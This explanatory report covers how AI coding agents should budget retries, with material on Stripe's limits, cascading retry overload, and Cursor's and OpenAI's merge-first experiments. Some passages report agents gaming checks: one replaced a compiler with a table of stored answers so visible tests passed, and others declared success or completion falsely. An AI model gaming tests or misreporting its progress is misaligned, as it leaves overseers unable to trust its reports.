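Suppose 70% of first versions are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right work and 30% of wrong work. After two acceptances and one rejection, the probability b that the work is right is 75%. If a revision fixes wrong work 30% of the time (r) and breaks right work 5% of the time (d), the threshold is 86%, and the loop should revise because b is below it. If d is 20%, the threshold is 60%, and the loop should keep the current version despite the rejection.

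In a stress test on school mathematics questions, this rule's final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of five compulsory rounds of revision, and it used 0.72 rounds on average. Five compulsory rounds are a weak baseline, because in some of the measured loops a revision spoiled a right answer about 94% of the time. The odds calculation also treats repeated checks as independent, but model judges often make the same mistake. For checkers too unreliable to support these estimates, Wu and colleagues propose replacing the current version only if the checker accepts the new one clearly more often.

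### Stripe's two rounds

Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part article from February 2026, describes how the payments company limits its own coding agents. Each week, Stripe merges over 1,300 changes written entirely by the agents, all of them reviewed by people.

At Stripe, each agent works in an isolated copy of the development system. Before it submits anything, a local program picks the relevant style and error checks and runs them in under five seconds, and the agent repeats this step until its work is ready to submit. Stripe's test system then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million and applies automatic fixes where they exist. If failures remain, the agent gets one more chance to fix them, and the tests run again. After that second run, the branch (the copy of the code with the agent's change) goes back to the agent's human operator.

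Stripe limits the number of full test runs because they use tokens, computing and time, and because it expects diminishing returns from repeating them. A five-second local check uses very few resources, so the agent can repeat it, but a full run is worthwhile only if it helps fix a useful share of the failures.

Stripe also reports that an agent's imperfect work is often an excellent starting point for an engineer. That lowers H, the cost of a hand-off, which justifies fewer attempts. In the worked example with a perfect checker, halving H to $30 cuts the best budget from eight attempts to four.

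Stripe published no comparison with other limits, so two rounds may be too few or too many. It also didn't say how often the second round succeeds, which would be the most useful figure for deciding whether to add a third.

### Tries, money, time or progress

Capping the number of attempts fits the stopping rule best, but it doesn't restrict how long each attempt runs. Liufu and colleagues therefore also limited each attempt to 30 minutes and 100 exchanges between the model and its tools.

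A spending limit controls the bill directly if it covers the main costs. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of small coding agents, capped each run at 262,144 generated tokens to guard against long or repetitive runs. That cap leaves out input tokens, which were the main cost in the runs by Bai and colleagues. Letting the agent propose its own budget isn't safe either. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their token use, the predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were usually too low.

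A time limit makes sense if someone is waiting for the result, or if a person needs enough time left to finish the task before a deadline. But a slow server can use up the time without the agent doing any work.

Agents may also work differently if they know how much of their budget is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a web research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches per question. It used about 14 and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly, at a cost of 9.9 cents per question. With a limit of ten searches and a running count of how many remained, it answered 12.8% correctly at 6.8 cents per question. Raising the limit does little for an agent that stops searching early.

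None of these limits can distinguish a difficult task from an impossible one. A no-progress limit is meant to do so by stopping the agent after a set number of tries without a better result. In a small example from *Knowing When to Stop*, an article for the investor a16z, Li (2026) asked Claude Code to improve a web page until it scored 100 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates pages. An artificial delay of 2.2 seconds made any score above about 89 impossible.

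The first $1.40 took the score from 26 to 89. The other $2.84, or 67% of the spending, brought no improvement, and each turn cost more than the last as the conversation grew. Around the fifth try, the agent concluded that the goal was impossible and reported this, but a second model checking the goal sent it back 14 times. A limit of three turns without a better score would probably have saved most of that $2.84. This was only one run on a page built to fail, but the same thing could happen whenever someone sets a target the agent cannot reach.

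The number of tries without improvement to allow before stopping depends on how often progress is possible. Suppose 20% of goals are out of reach, and each try at the others has a 40% chance of improving the score. The first try then has a 32% chance of helping. That chance falls to 19% after three tries without improvement and to under 10% after five. The limit also has to allow for repairs that lower the score at first.

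A no-progress limit also depends on a good measure of progress. The agent that replaced a real compiler with a table of stored answers was making progress on the visible tests, so a limit based on those tests would not have stopped it. Spending and the number of attempts still need separate limits in case the score keeps rising for the wrong reasons.

### When attempts get cheaper

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI. The cost of a wrong acceptance and of a person's time don't fall with it. A 13-fold fall in the price of an attempt changes the budgets in the worked example very unevenly:

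| Wrong work accepted | Best budget at $2 an attempt | Best budget at about 15 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 4 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 116 |

With the 0.2% checker, the best budget would stay at nine attempts even if attempts were free, because beyond nine the risk of accepting a wrong result outweighs the saving from fewer hand-offs. The operator can take full advantage of cheap attempts only with the perfect checker.

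A budget of 116 attempts is also too high for most real work, because c includes more than the cost of the model's tokens. If test runs made up 50 cents of the original $2, and only the other $1.50 became 13 times cheaper, the best budget with a perfect checker would be 29 attempts.

The 13-fold figure may not apply to agents. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured it on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that one of them consists of multiple-choice questions, which are much shorter than an agent's tasks. The fall in costs also slowed, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter after two years, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish report on the research. The slower rate is a little under fivefold a year.

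*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. So an operator who always moves to the newest model may keep paying about $2 an attempt.

Switching to a stronger model can save more than making attempts cheaper. If a stronger model at the same price doubled the first-attempt success rate from 30% to 60%, the saving per task with the 2% checker would rise from $2.84 to $26.48. Free attempts with the old model would raise it only to $4.84. This comparison assumes that the checker catches the stronger model's mistakes equally well, but the HumanEval results suggest that it may not.

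Even very small gains are worth buying if attempts are cheap enough. Li cites a test of web agents in which going from one sample to 10 raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, and going from 10 to 20 added 0.2 percentage points. If each success saves a $60 hand-off, those 0.2 points are worth 12 cents per task. The last 10 samples would pay for themselves only if they cost less than 12 cents in total and led to no extra wrong acceptances.

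## How do retries overload shared systems, and what prevents it?

The budgets so far don't account for the effect of one task's retries on other tasks. Thousands of agents may share a test server, a database or a language-model server, and if it slows down, they may all retry at once. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client (the program making the call) takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does little harm when failures are rare, but when a server is failing because it is overloaded, retries add to the load.

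Before anyone built language-model agents, engineers working on this problem used the term "retry budget" to mean a limit on the share of a service's traffic that could be retries. Each of these retries repeats a single call, such as a database query, rather than a whole attempt at a task.

### Four tries at three layers

The chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* in Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a website where code in the user's browser calls a frontend server, which calls a backend server, which calls the database. If the browser, frontend and backend each try up to four times, one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. In Amazon's example, five layers with three tries each can send 3⁵ = 243 requests.

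These are worst cases, in which every request fails. The 64 requests go out one after another and stop at the first success. If the database fails each request independently with probability p, it receives an average of

(1 − p^64) / (1 − p)

requests per click. That is two if half of requests fail, 10 if 90% fail and 47 if 99% fail, so layered retries add far more load in an outage than during scattered failures. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give an upper limit of 6.6 for three layers at a 50% failure rate, but that applies when every layer is failing, not just the database.

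Retries also raise the failure rate of an overloaded service. In another of Google's examples, a backend can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest, while users send 10,100. It rejects 100 in the first second. Those are retried a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so it rejects 200, then 300 the second after that. If this continues for a minute, the excess grows from 1% of capacity to 60%. Even if users then send only 9,000 new requests a second, the overload may continue, because rejecting requests also takes work and some servers may have crashed.

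### A cap per request and a cap per client

*Handling Overload*, another chapter of Google's book, describes two limits on retries. A client may try any one request up to three times, and it retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests.

Suppose clients send 1,000 new requests a second to a service that is rejecting nearly all of them. The service receives almost 3,000 requests a second under the first limit alone, and about 1,100 under both limits. If it were rejecting only 5% of requests, clients could retry all of those, so the 10% limit matters only when failures are widespread. Jarmak recommends the same kind of limit for coding agents, because a cap on each task's retries still allows a surge when many tasks fail together.

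The 10% limit also blocks some useful retries. If 30% of requests fail at random on a service with plenty of spare capacity, only about a third of the failed requests can be retried.

With a 10% retry limit at each of three layers, the database receives at most about 1.1³ = 1.33 times its normal traffic, rather than 64 times. *Handling Overload* also restricts retries to the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. When that layer stops trying, it passes a "don't retry" error to the layers above.

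### Backoff, token buckets and circuit breakers

Backoff means waiting longer before each retry. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which sets out the cloud provider's 2026 rules, gives the formula

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, b × 2^r),

where r is the number of retries already made. The base delay b is one second if the service rejected the request because of a rate limit, and 0.05 seconds for other temporary faults. After a rate-limit error, the first retry therefore waits up to one second, the second up to two and the third up to four.

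The random factor, called jitter, keeps clients from retrying at the same time. If 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and all wait exactly one second, their retries cause another spike. Jitter spreads those retries over the second. Mehan and Saluja found a random delay in only one of 113 retry settings from popular Python projects, and 35 had no delay. The settings came from 23 projects, so these proportions are rough.

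Backoff delays retries but doesn't reduce their number. AWS's usual limit is three tries, and after rate-limit errors the two waits between them total 1.5 seconds on average. A service that stays overloaded for ten minutes therefore still gets nearly three times its normal traffic.

A token bucket reduces the number of retries. In AWS's version, each client starts with 500 tokens, which are unrelated to text tokens. A retry removes five tokens after a rate-limit error and 14 after another temporary fault. A request that succeeds on its first try adds one token, and a successful retry returns the tokens it removed. When the bucket runs out, the client reports failures immediately instead of retrying. If a service goes down completely, each client can make only about 35 retries before its bucket runs out.

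According to AWS, the bucket starts to drain when more than about 22% of requests fail. That figure is right if each try fails independently. If the same requests fail all three times, each one uses 28 tokens, and the bucket starts to drain once 3.4% of requests fail. One broken database table could then use up the retries for everything else the client does.

A circuit breaker blocks every call to a service, including first tries, once the failure rate passes a threshold such as 50%. After a pause of perhaps 30 seconds, it lets calls through again. This reduces load more than a token bucket does, but it also blocks calls that would have succeeded. Amazon prefers token buckets, according to its Builders' Library, because a breaker's sudden switch between modes is difficult to test and can delay recovery. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a compromise that turns off only retries to a service that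 has rejected more than 20% of requests for 30 seconds, then restores them gradually.

Mehan and Saluja report a simulation in which retries lowered the success rate. When three of five linked services failed 60% of their requests, the success rate was 55.4% without retries and 41.5% with up to three retries, even with backoff and jitter. But the retries also increased the number of requests by 34%, and dividing 55.4% by 1.34 gives 41.3%, close to the reported rate with retries. The same calculation matches the results in the other two scenarios. The success rate therefore probably counts each retry as a separate request. If so, the retries wasted work but didn't reduce the number of calls that succeeded.

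### Overload that outlasts its cause

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, gave the name "metastable failure" to overload that continues after its original cause has gone. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a small example in which a server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry it up to five times. New requests arrive at 15 a second for ten minutes, then return to five a second.

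If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the server doesn't recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation. A full queue takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has usually given up and sent another. The server stays busy, but almost no client gets an answer. With a limit of 35, the server rejects excess requests early and a full queue clears in 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers before giving up and the server recovers.

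Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a simple safety condition. If retries can multiply the load by at most w, and overload doesn't also reduce the server's capacity C, the system can't get stuck as long as its normal load is below

C / w.

With three tries per request, w is 3, so the server is safe only below a third of its capacity. Limiting retries to 10% of first tries lowers w to 1.1 and raises the safe level to 91% of capacity. Leaving two thirds of the capacity unused is expensive, so operators often run their systems above the safe level. Whether these systems then get stuck depends on the disturbance's size and duration.

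Huang and colleagues found 22 probable metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly by searching public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of them going. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days. The researchers were looking for this kind of failure, so the sample doesn't show what share of all outages it causes. In more than half of the incidents, engineers had to cut the load, for example by dropping requests, because fixing the original fault wasn't enough.

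### An overloaded language-model server

An agent calls its language model at nearly every step, so the model's server is a likely place for retries to pile up. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, with a small Qwen model on one graphics processor (GPU). Calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a call after two minutes and retried up to three times.

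The surge left about three minutes of unfinished work, which is longer than clients would wait. Without retries, the server was back to normal within nine minutes. With retries, it answered none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. Clients sent each of those calls four times, which raised the load from 60% of capacity to 240%.

Without cancellation, the server went on working for clients that had left. Cancelling each call when its client gave up didn't, on its own, restore service in any run with retries on, and this model answered only 13% to 15% of the calls that arrived after the surge. Each retry went to the back of a queue about two minutes long and typically reached the front less than half a second before its deadline. The client then gave up soon after the server began reading the prompt, and its next retry went to the back of the queue.

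With vLLM's usual settings, about 84% of the prompt text the server processed belonged to calls it later cancelled. Roughly half of that work was already on the GPU when the cancellation arrived, so the server couldn't stop it. The retry couldn't reuse it either. An operator might not have noticed, because vLLM's standard prompt-token counter missed about half of the work. It counts a prompt only once the answer has begun.

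Two other remedies restored service. One was a retry budget that capped retries at 10% of the number of first tries. The other was coalescing, in which a proxy (a program between the clients and the server) connects a retry to the work already under way for the same call instead of starting that work again.

| Treatment of retries | Service recovered | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
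| Each starts new work | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them after the two-minute deadline |

The retry budget helped later calls succeed but barely helped those made during the surge. For an agent that can't finish its task without an answer, a late answer is usually better than none. Coalescing lets a retry join earlier work, but only while that work is still running. When the proxy cancelled calls immediately, retries had nothing to join and the server didn't recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed this.

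A proxy that uses both remedies should look for existing work on a call before it checks the retry budget. With the budget check first, the proxy refused more than 1,100 retries per run, over half of them for calls the server was still working on, and left 77 to 146 of the later calls unanswered. With the lookup first, it refused no retries and answered every call. Most of the extra answers were late, and the share of calls answered within two minutes rose by less than one percentage point.

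Across the experiments, 80 of 137 runs recovered. In all 80, the proxy created new work more slowly than the server could finish it (27 of them had retries turned off, which guaranteed this). The number of client tries didn't distinguish the runs that recovered from those that didn't. An operator should therefore count the new work that retries create. Staying below capacity isn't always enough, though, since one run that created work at 98% of capacity didn't recover.

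Zhang and Wang used artificial prompts, a single server and one retry policy. After a smaller surge, which left less than a minute of unfinished work, the server recovered even with retries on. By the same reasoning, if clients waited ten minutes before giving up, it would take about ten minutes of unfinished work to start the cycle.

### Is the service busy, or is the result wrong?

When a coding agent's test run fails, the agent may have written a bad patch, or the test server may be overloaded. Waiting can fix an overload but not a bad patch. An agent that mistakes an overload for a bad patch may edit correct code and then start another test run, which adds to the overload. If it wrongly blames the server, it wastes time waiting for the same test to fail again.

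The loop should therefore handle an unavailable service and a wrong result separately. If the service is unavailable, the loop should resend the same call after a random delay, within a retry budget for the whole client, and not count this as another attempt at the task. If the result is wrong, it should count the attempt and give the agent the failed test. Suppose 200 agents share a test server that goes down for ten minutes, and each agent may make four two-minute attempts. If the loop counts every failed test run as a bad patch, all 200 agents use up their attempts before the server comes back, and people receive 200 tasks, some with correct patches.

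Error codes often show whether a retry could work. AWS's software retries after timeouts and rate-limit errors, but immediately reports invalid requests and missing permissions, because those requests would fail again. The loop has to pass these codes to the agent, since an agent that sees only "the tool failed" can't tell whether to retry.

Some errors can be either temporary or permanent. A record that another server has just created may be missing at first and appear a moment later, so a "not found" error is sometimes worth a retry. A timeout can recur on every retry if the request is too large to finish before the deadline. A timeout also doesn't show whether the action took place, which matters for a payment or a deletion. If the service is answering similar requests normally, more waiting probably won't help.

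## Can a system merge first and repair later?

The loops described so far check each change before accepting it. A team can instead merge changes that may be faulty into its shared code and rely on later changes to repair them. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, both tried versions of this policy and reported large gains in speed. The policy's success depends on how soon someone notices each fault and how long the repair takes.

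### Thousands of agents build a browser

In late 2025, Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began using agents to write a web browser. He published a first account in January 2026, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and a longer one followed in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

A single agent lost track of the plan and kept announcing success far too early. Lin then had agents with equal roles claim tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Without locks, they still avoided the hard parts of the browser and made small, safe changes.

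Separate roles worked better. A planner wrote the plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. But each round had to wait for the slowest worker. Lin removed the separate planner and let the executor plan continuously. The executor then had too many jobs, and it sometimes stopped assigning work or declared the project finished when it wasn't.

In the final design, a planner divides the project into parts and can give any part to another planner, which may divide it again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then reports to the planner that requested it. At first, every change had to pass through an "integrator", an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. Hundreds of workers were left waiting for it, so Lin removed it.

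Lin also tried requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be completely correct. A single typo could then halt the whole system, as agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. When Lin allowed small errors, agents could keep working and leave the error to another agent. The system ran for a week without human help and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour.

Lin reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant", but he published no error counts over time. He said in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that agents usually fixed small errors within a few commits. Willison notes that the project had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if the agents made all of them in that week, the average was under 180 an hour, far below the peak.

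In a later run, the agents reorganised the browser into many self-contained packages. This left the code badly broken, but they got it working again within a few days. Lin still wouldn't release the shared code as it stands. The proposed remedy is a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and fixes the remaining errors before release.

### How many errors are open at once?

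If errors enter the code at a steady rate and agents keep up with them, the average number of open errors is

errors entering per hour × hours each one stays open.

If agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 3% of them are faulty, and each fault takes half an hour to repair, then 30 faults enter the code every hour and about 15 are open at any time. The 3% and the half hour are illustrative, since Cursor published neither figure. The share of faulty changes depends on which agent makes them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days and found larger differences between agents than between agents and people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

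A small, steady number of open errors can keep a program broken nearly all the time. If errors arrive at random, agents repair them independently, and 15 are open on average, the chance that none is open at a given moment is e^(−15), or about one in three million. For the code to be free of errors half the time, the average repair would have to take about 83 seconds.

This helps explain the first outside criticism of the browser. Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the program didn't compile. The compiler stopped with 34 errors, none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and recent changes had been added despite failing automatic checks.

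These findings are compatible with a steady error rate, because at the peak rate agents make 100 commits in six minutes, and with 15 errors open, probably none of the 100 would compile. The findings would also fit code that was getting steadily worse. They do show that Cursor presented the project without a working version for outsiders to build. The green branch would later be meant to provide one.

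Lin, posting online as wilsonzlin, said that the build errors had since been fixed and that the failing check wasn't a standard one. A browser developer replied that the design itself was wrong and could never support a real browser engine, a fault that a clean build wouldn't reveal. In Willison's interview a week after the criticism, the browser slowly displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. It couldn't run JavaScript because an agent had switched that feature off while others were still working on it.

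If errors enter faster than agents can fix them, the backlog keeps growing. With 30 errors entering every hour and agents able to fix only 25, it grows by five an hour and reaches 840 after a week. Agents would then take more than 33 hours to reach a new error.

Errors can also cause further errors, as when an agent copies a faulty function or works around it. Suppose that λ errors an hour enter from ordinary work, each stays open for an average of T hours, and each causes g more errors per hour while it is open. The number of open errors then settles at

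λT / (1 − gT),

provided that gT is below 1. With λ = 30 and T = 0.5, the result is 15 errors if g is 0, 30 if g is 1, and 150 if g is 1.8. If g is 2 or more, the number grows without limit. A system can therefore look stable for a long time and then get out of control after a modest rise in repair time.

Something like this happened in a later Cursor experiment, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor had its original system and a redesigned one build the database program SQLite from its manual. Using the model Grok 4.5, the original system made 68,000 commits in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents' changes to the same file clash. One file accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts. Conflicts became more and more frequent until Cursor paused the run.

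The redesigned system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a hidden set of database tests. It used a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, split up files that had grown too large, and had several reviewers with different information check the work. Lin made all these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

These counts show that the original system couldn't always keep its problems at a steady level. They don't give the missing error rates for the browser, because a merge conflict isn't the same as a faulty commit. With another combination of models, the original system eventually passed every test, but its database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new system's engine.

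### Optional review at OpenAI

OpenAI's experiment had far fewer changes and a different reason for merging early. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, its Codex agents produced about a million lines of code and the team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, or about 14 per working day. At that rate, agents can't have been colliding as they did at Cursor. The team merged early because its engineers' time was scarce. It had three engineers at first and later seven.

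People may review a change but don't have to. The agent reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews and revises the change until the agent reviewers are satisfied. Few checks can block a merge, and if a test fails unpredictably, the team often deals with it in a later run. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can look at, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

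The argument holds only if corrections really are cheap. Suppose that waiting for a review costs W per change, a share p of changes is faulty, and a review catches a share c of the faults. Let X be the extra cost of dealing with a fault after the merge rather than before it, including any harm in the meantime. Merging without review is cheaper if

W > pcX.

If waiting for review costs $20 per change, 3% of changes are faulty and review catches half of those, merging first is cheaper as long as a fault that review would have caught costs less than about $1,333 on average. A misplaced button costs much less than that to fix later, but a leak of customer records may cost far more, and no later change can undo it.

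The engineers did some of the correction themselves. The agents copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". With three engineers and an average of about 70 changes a week, that is around 20 minutes of cleaning per change, which would have been enough time for a short review of each one.

The team couldn't keep up through its Friday sessions, so it wrote its standards into the repository as rules. Background agents now look for code that breaks the rules and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Automatic checks also enforce the program's structure, for example by limiting which parts may depend on which others, so the policy is stricter than "merge anything". OpenAI published no defect rates or repair times, so its claim that corrections take little effort rests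 on the team's own experience.

Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team with a low output. The team also doesn't know whether the program's design will stay coherent over several years. The program's users were mostly OpenAI employees, who probably tolerated more faults than paying customers would.

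### Fast repair and error budgets

The idea of accepting failures and concentrating on repair predates coding agents. In *Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), David Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford argued that engineers should treat hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as facts to cope with. They wanted designers, who had focused on making failures rarer, to work on making recovery faster.

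Their argument starts from the usual formula for availability, the share of time that a system works:

availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair),

where both times are averages. A service that runs for 720 hours between failures and takes three hours to repair is available 99.59% of the time. Making failures ten times rarer raises this to 99.96%, and so does cutting the repair time to 18 minutes. Repair time is also easier to measure, because engineers can cause a failure on purpose and time the recovery, whereas they may wait months for a natural one.

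Patterson and colleagues proposed tools for this, such as an undo function that returns the system to an earlier state, lets the operator repair the fault and then replays the users' work. The simplest equivalent for a merged change is to revert it, which can be much faster than working out a correct fix. Reverting gets harder once other changes depend on the faulty one, which may happen within minutes at 1,000 commits an hour.

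An error budget is the amount of failure that an availability target allows. A service with a target of 99.9% may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At Google, developers can release changes freely while some of the budget remains. When it runs out, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability.

The monthly budget allows eight bad changes if each takes the whole service down for five minutes, but only two if recovery takes 20 minutes. OpenAI's team merged about 300 changes a month. At that rate, the budget allows up to 2.7% of changes to cause a five-minute outage, or 0.7% to cause a 20-minute one.

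Cursor's peak rate would produce 720,000 commits in a month, and the budget would allow only one in 90,000 to cause a five-minute outage. No service could run directly on shared code that changes so quickly and so often contains errors. A green branch avoids this problem because only the snapshots reach users, and an agent can repair each snapshot first.

### Faults that nobody notices

An outage is easy to notice, but a silent defect may never be found. An online shop that charges the wrong tax is still up, so the mistake uses none of its error budget. An error stays open until someone finds it and fixes it, and fast repair shortens only the time it takes to fix.

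In the example with 30 errors an hour, suppose 1% go unnoticed. After a week, silent errors would number about 50, more than three times the 15 visible ones, and would keep accumulating. A team that counted only known errors would report a small, constant rate.

Cursor's browser was a favourable case because its language, Rust, has a strict compiler that catches many mistakes before a program can run. Python catches fewer. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in a Python script in Intel's camera software, but never defined it. The script would crash on reaching that line, yet the fault stayed in the code for more than three weeks.

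Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in public projects and found 484,366 new issues. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code. The total number still open rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026.

Much of that growth reflects the larger number of AI-written commits, and some of the issues were too recent for anyone to have fixed them. Most of the issues were also minor, since 89.3% were "code smells", signs of poor style or structure that don't necessarily make a program go wrong. The study has no matching figures for human code, so it doesn't show that people leave fewer issues behind.

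*EvoWeb* (2026) shows the difference between visible and hidden errors. Agents extended web applications through a series of requests, and the researchers checked each version. With one model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the application failed to build after 2.5% of requests but had runtime errors after 36.6%. Across the models, these errors became more common as the applications grew. Failed tool calls, which an agent sees at once, were almost unrelated to the quality of the result, because the agent usually fixed them in its next step.

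Agents rarely repair earlier faults that they can't see. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three changes to real Python projects and kept the tests hidden. When an agent began its second or third change, its existing code already failed earlier tests in two thirds of cases. Only 1.9% of the changes that started from such code ended with every test passing. Nobody had asked the agents to look for old faults, so the result applies to teams that rely on ordinary later work to find them.

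### Code that decays while its tests pass

Some damage doesn't make any test fail, because a program can do everything its users want while its code becomes harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps, in which agents had to extend their own work. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic fixes. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

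The agents never saw the tests. After each step, the researchers ran them and also measured the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It gives each function a mass of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%.

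Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity increased during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly by writing nearly the same code for each of seven options. The average cost per step more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

Erosion rose in only 53% of 473 human-written Python projects, and it rose about five times more slowly per step than in the agents' code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the agents started with nothing and added a major feature at each step. Many of the human projects were mature, and a step in their history could be a small fix.

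Asking for better code helped at first but mostly didn't stop the decay. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test, including those from earlier steps, fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The 14.8% was the highest share of any model in the study, though newer models have since come out.

How much this decay slows later work is less certain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the browser's code among the 5% hardest to maintain and estimated that changes to it would take four times as long as in a well-built program. The company sells tools for measuring code quality, and it based the estimate on its own rating rather than on timing anyone's work on the browser.

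Pan and colleagues tested the effect on agents by giving them the same task twice, once in code with the developers' earlier changes and once with the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. But when their earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task, their success rate was 2.7 points higher than with the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the harm therefore came from faults left in the code and little, if any, from its structure.

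This is good evidence for running all the earlier tests before a merge, or at least on every snapshot, so that a failure shows up while the change that caused it is still recent. It is weaker evidence that structure doesn't matter, because the sequences had only three steps and the typical change was 17 lines in a project of under 2,000 lines. Structural problems may take longer to slow an agent down.

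Long-running loops may also make faults harder to see. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Coming Loop* that models tend to respond to a failure by adding a local defence, such as a fallback value, instead of removing its cause. Each defence makes the program look more robust but also makes it harder to understand. For example, a payment program that treats a missing price as zero no longer crashes, so the fault may go unnoticed until a customer gets something for free.

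## Which mistakes cannot be undone by trying again?

Reverting a faulty change restores the old code, but it doesn't undo what the program did while the fault was live. If a billing fault charges 300 customers twice, the company can revert the code in minutes, but it still owes 300 refunds. If the fault emails those customers each other's home addresses, no later fix can undo the disclosure.

Retries have the same limit. The formulas for repeated attempts assume that a failed attempt costs time and money but does no other damage. If each attempt has a chance h of doing lasting harm along the way, the chance of harm within k attempts is

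1 − (1 − h)^k.

With h at 0.5%, ten attempts do lasting harm 4.9% of the time. Checking the finished result can't lower this figure.

The stopping rule can allow for this by adding the average harm to the cost of each attempt. In the earlier example with a perfect checker, where an attempt cost $2 and a hand-off $60, the best budget was eight attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 also destroys data worth $10,000, the average cost of an attempt rises by $10 to $12, and the best budget falls to one attempt.

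### What an attempt leaves behind

An agent that works in its own copy of the code leaves nothing behind when it fails, because the loop deletes the copy and makes a new one. Even 50 failures use up only computing power and time.

A change to a live system is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects, with a known amount of effort, after finding the mistake. For example, lowering a server's memory limit is usually reversible. Reversibility often has a time limit. If a photo service keeps deleted pictures for 30 days, a deletion can't be undone after that. The period for undoing a mistake therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to notice it.

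Other effects are permanent as soon as they happen, such as a message that someone has read, a medical record shown to a stranger or data deleted without a backup. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but not once the recipient has emptied the account and disappeared.

A single task can involve isolated work, reversible changes and permanent effects. An agent fixing a login bug first edits an isolated copy of the code. Merging the patch changes the live website, but that change can be reversed. If the patch lets a stranger read someone's messages, reversing it does not undo the disclosure.

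### Making actions safe to repeat

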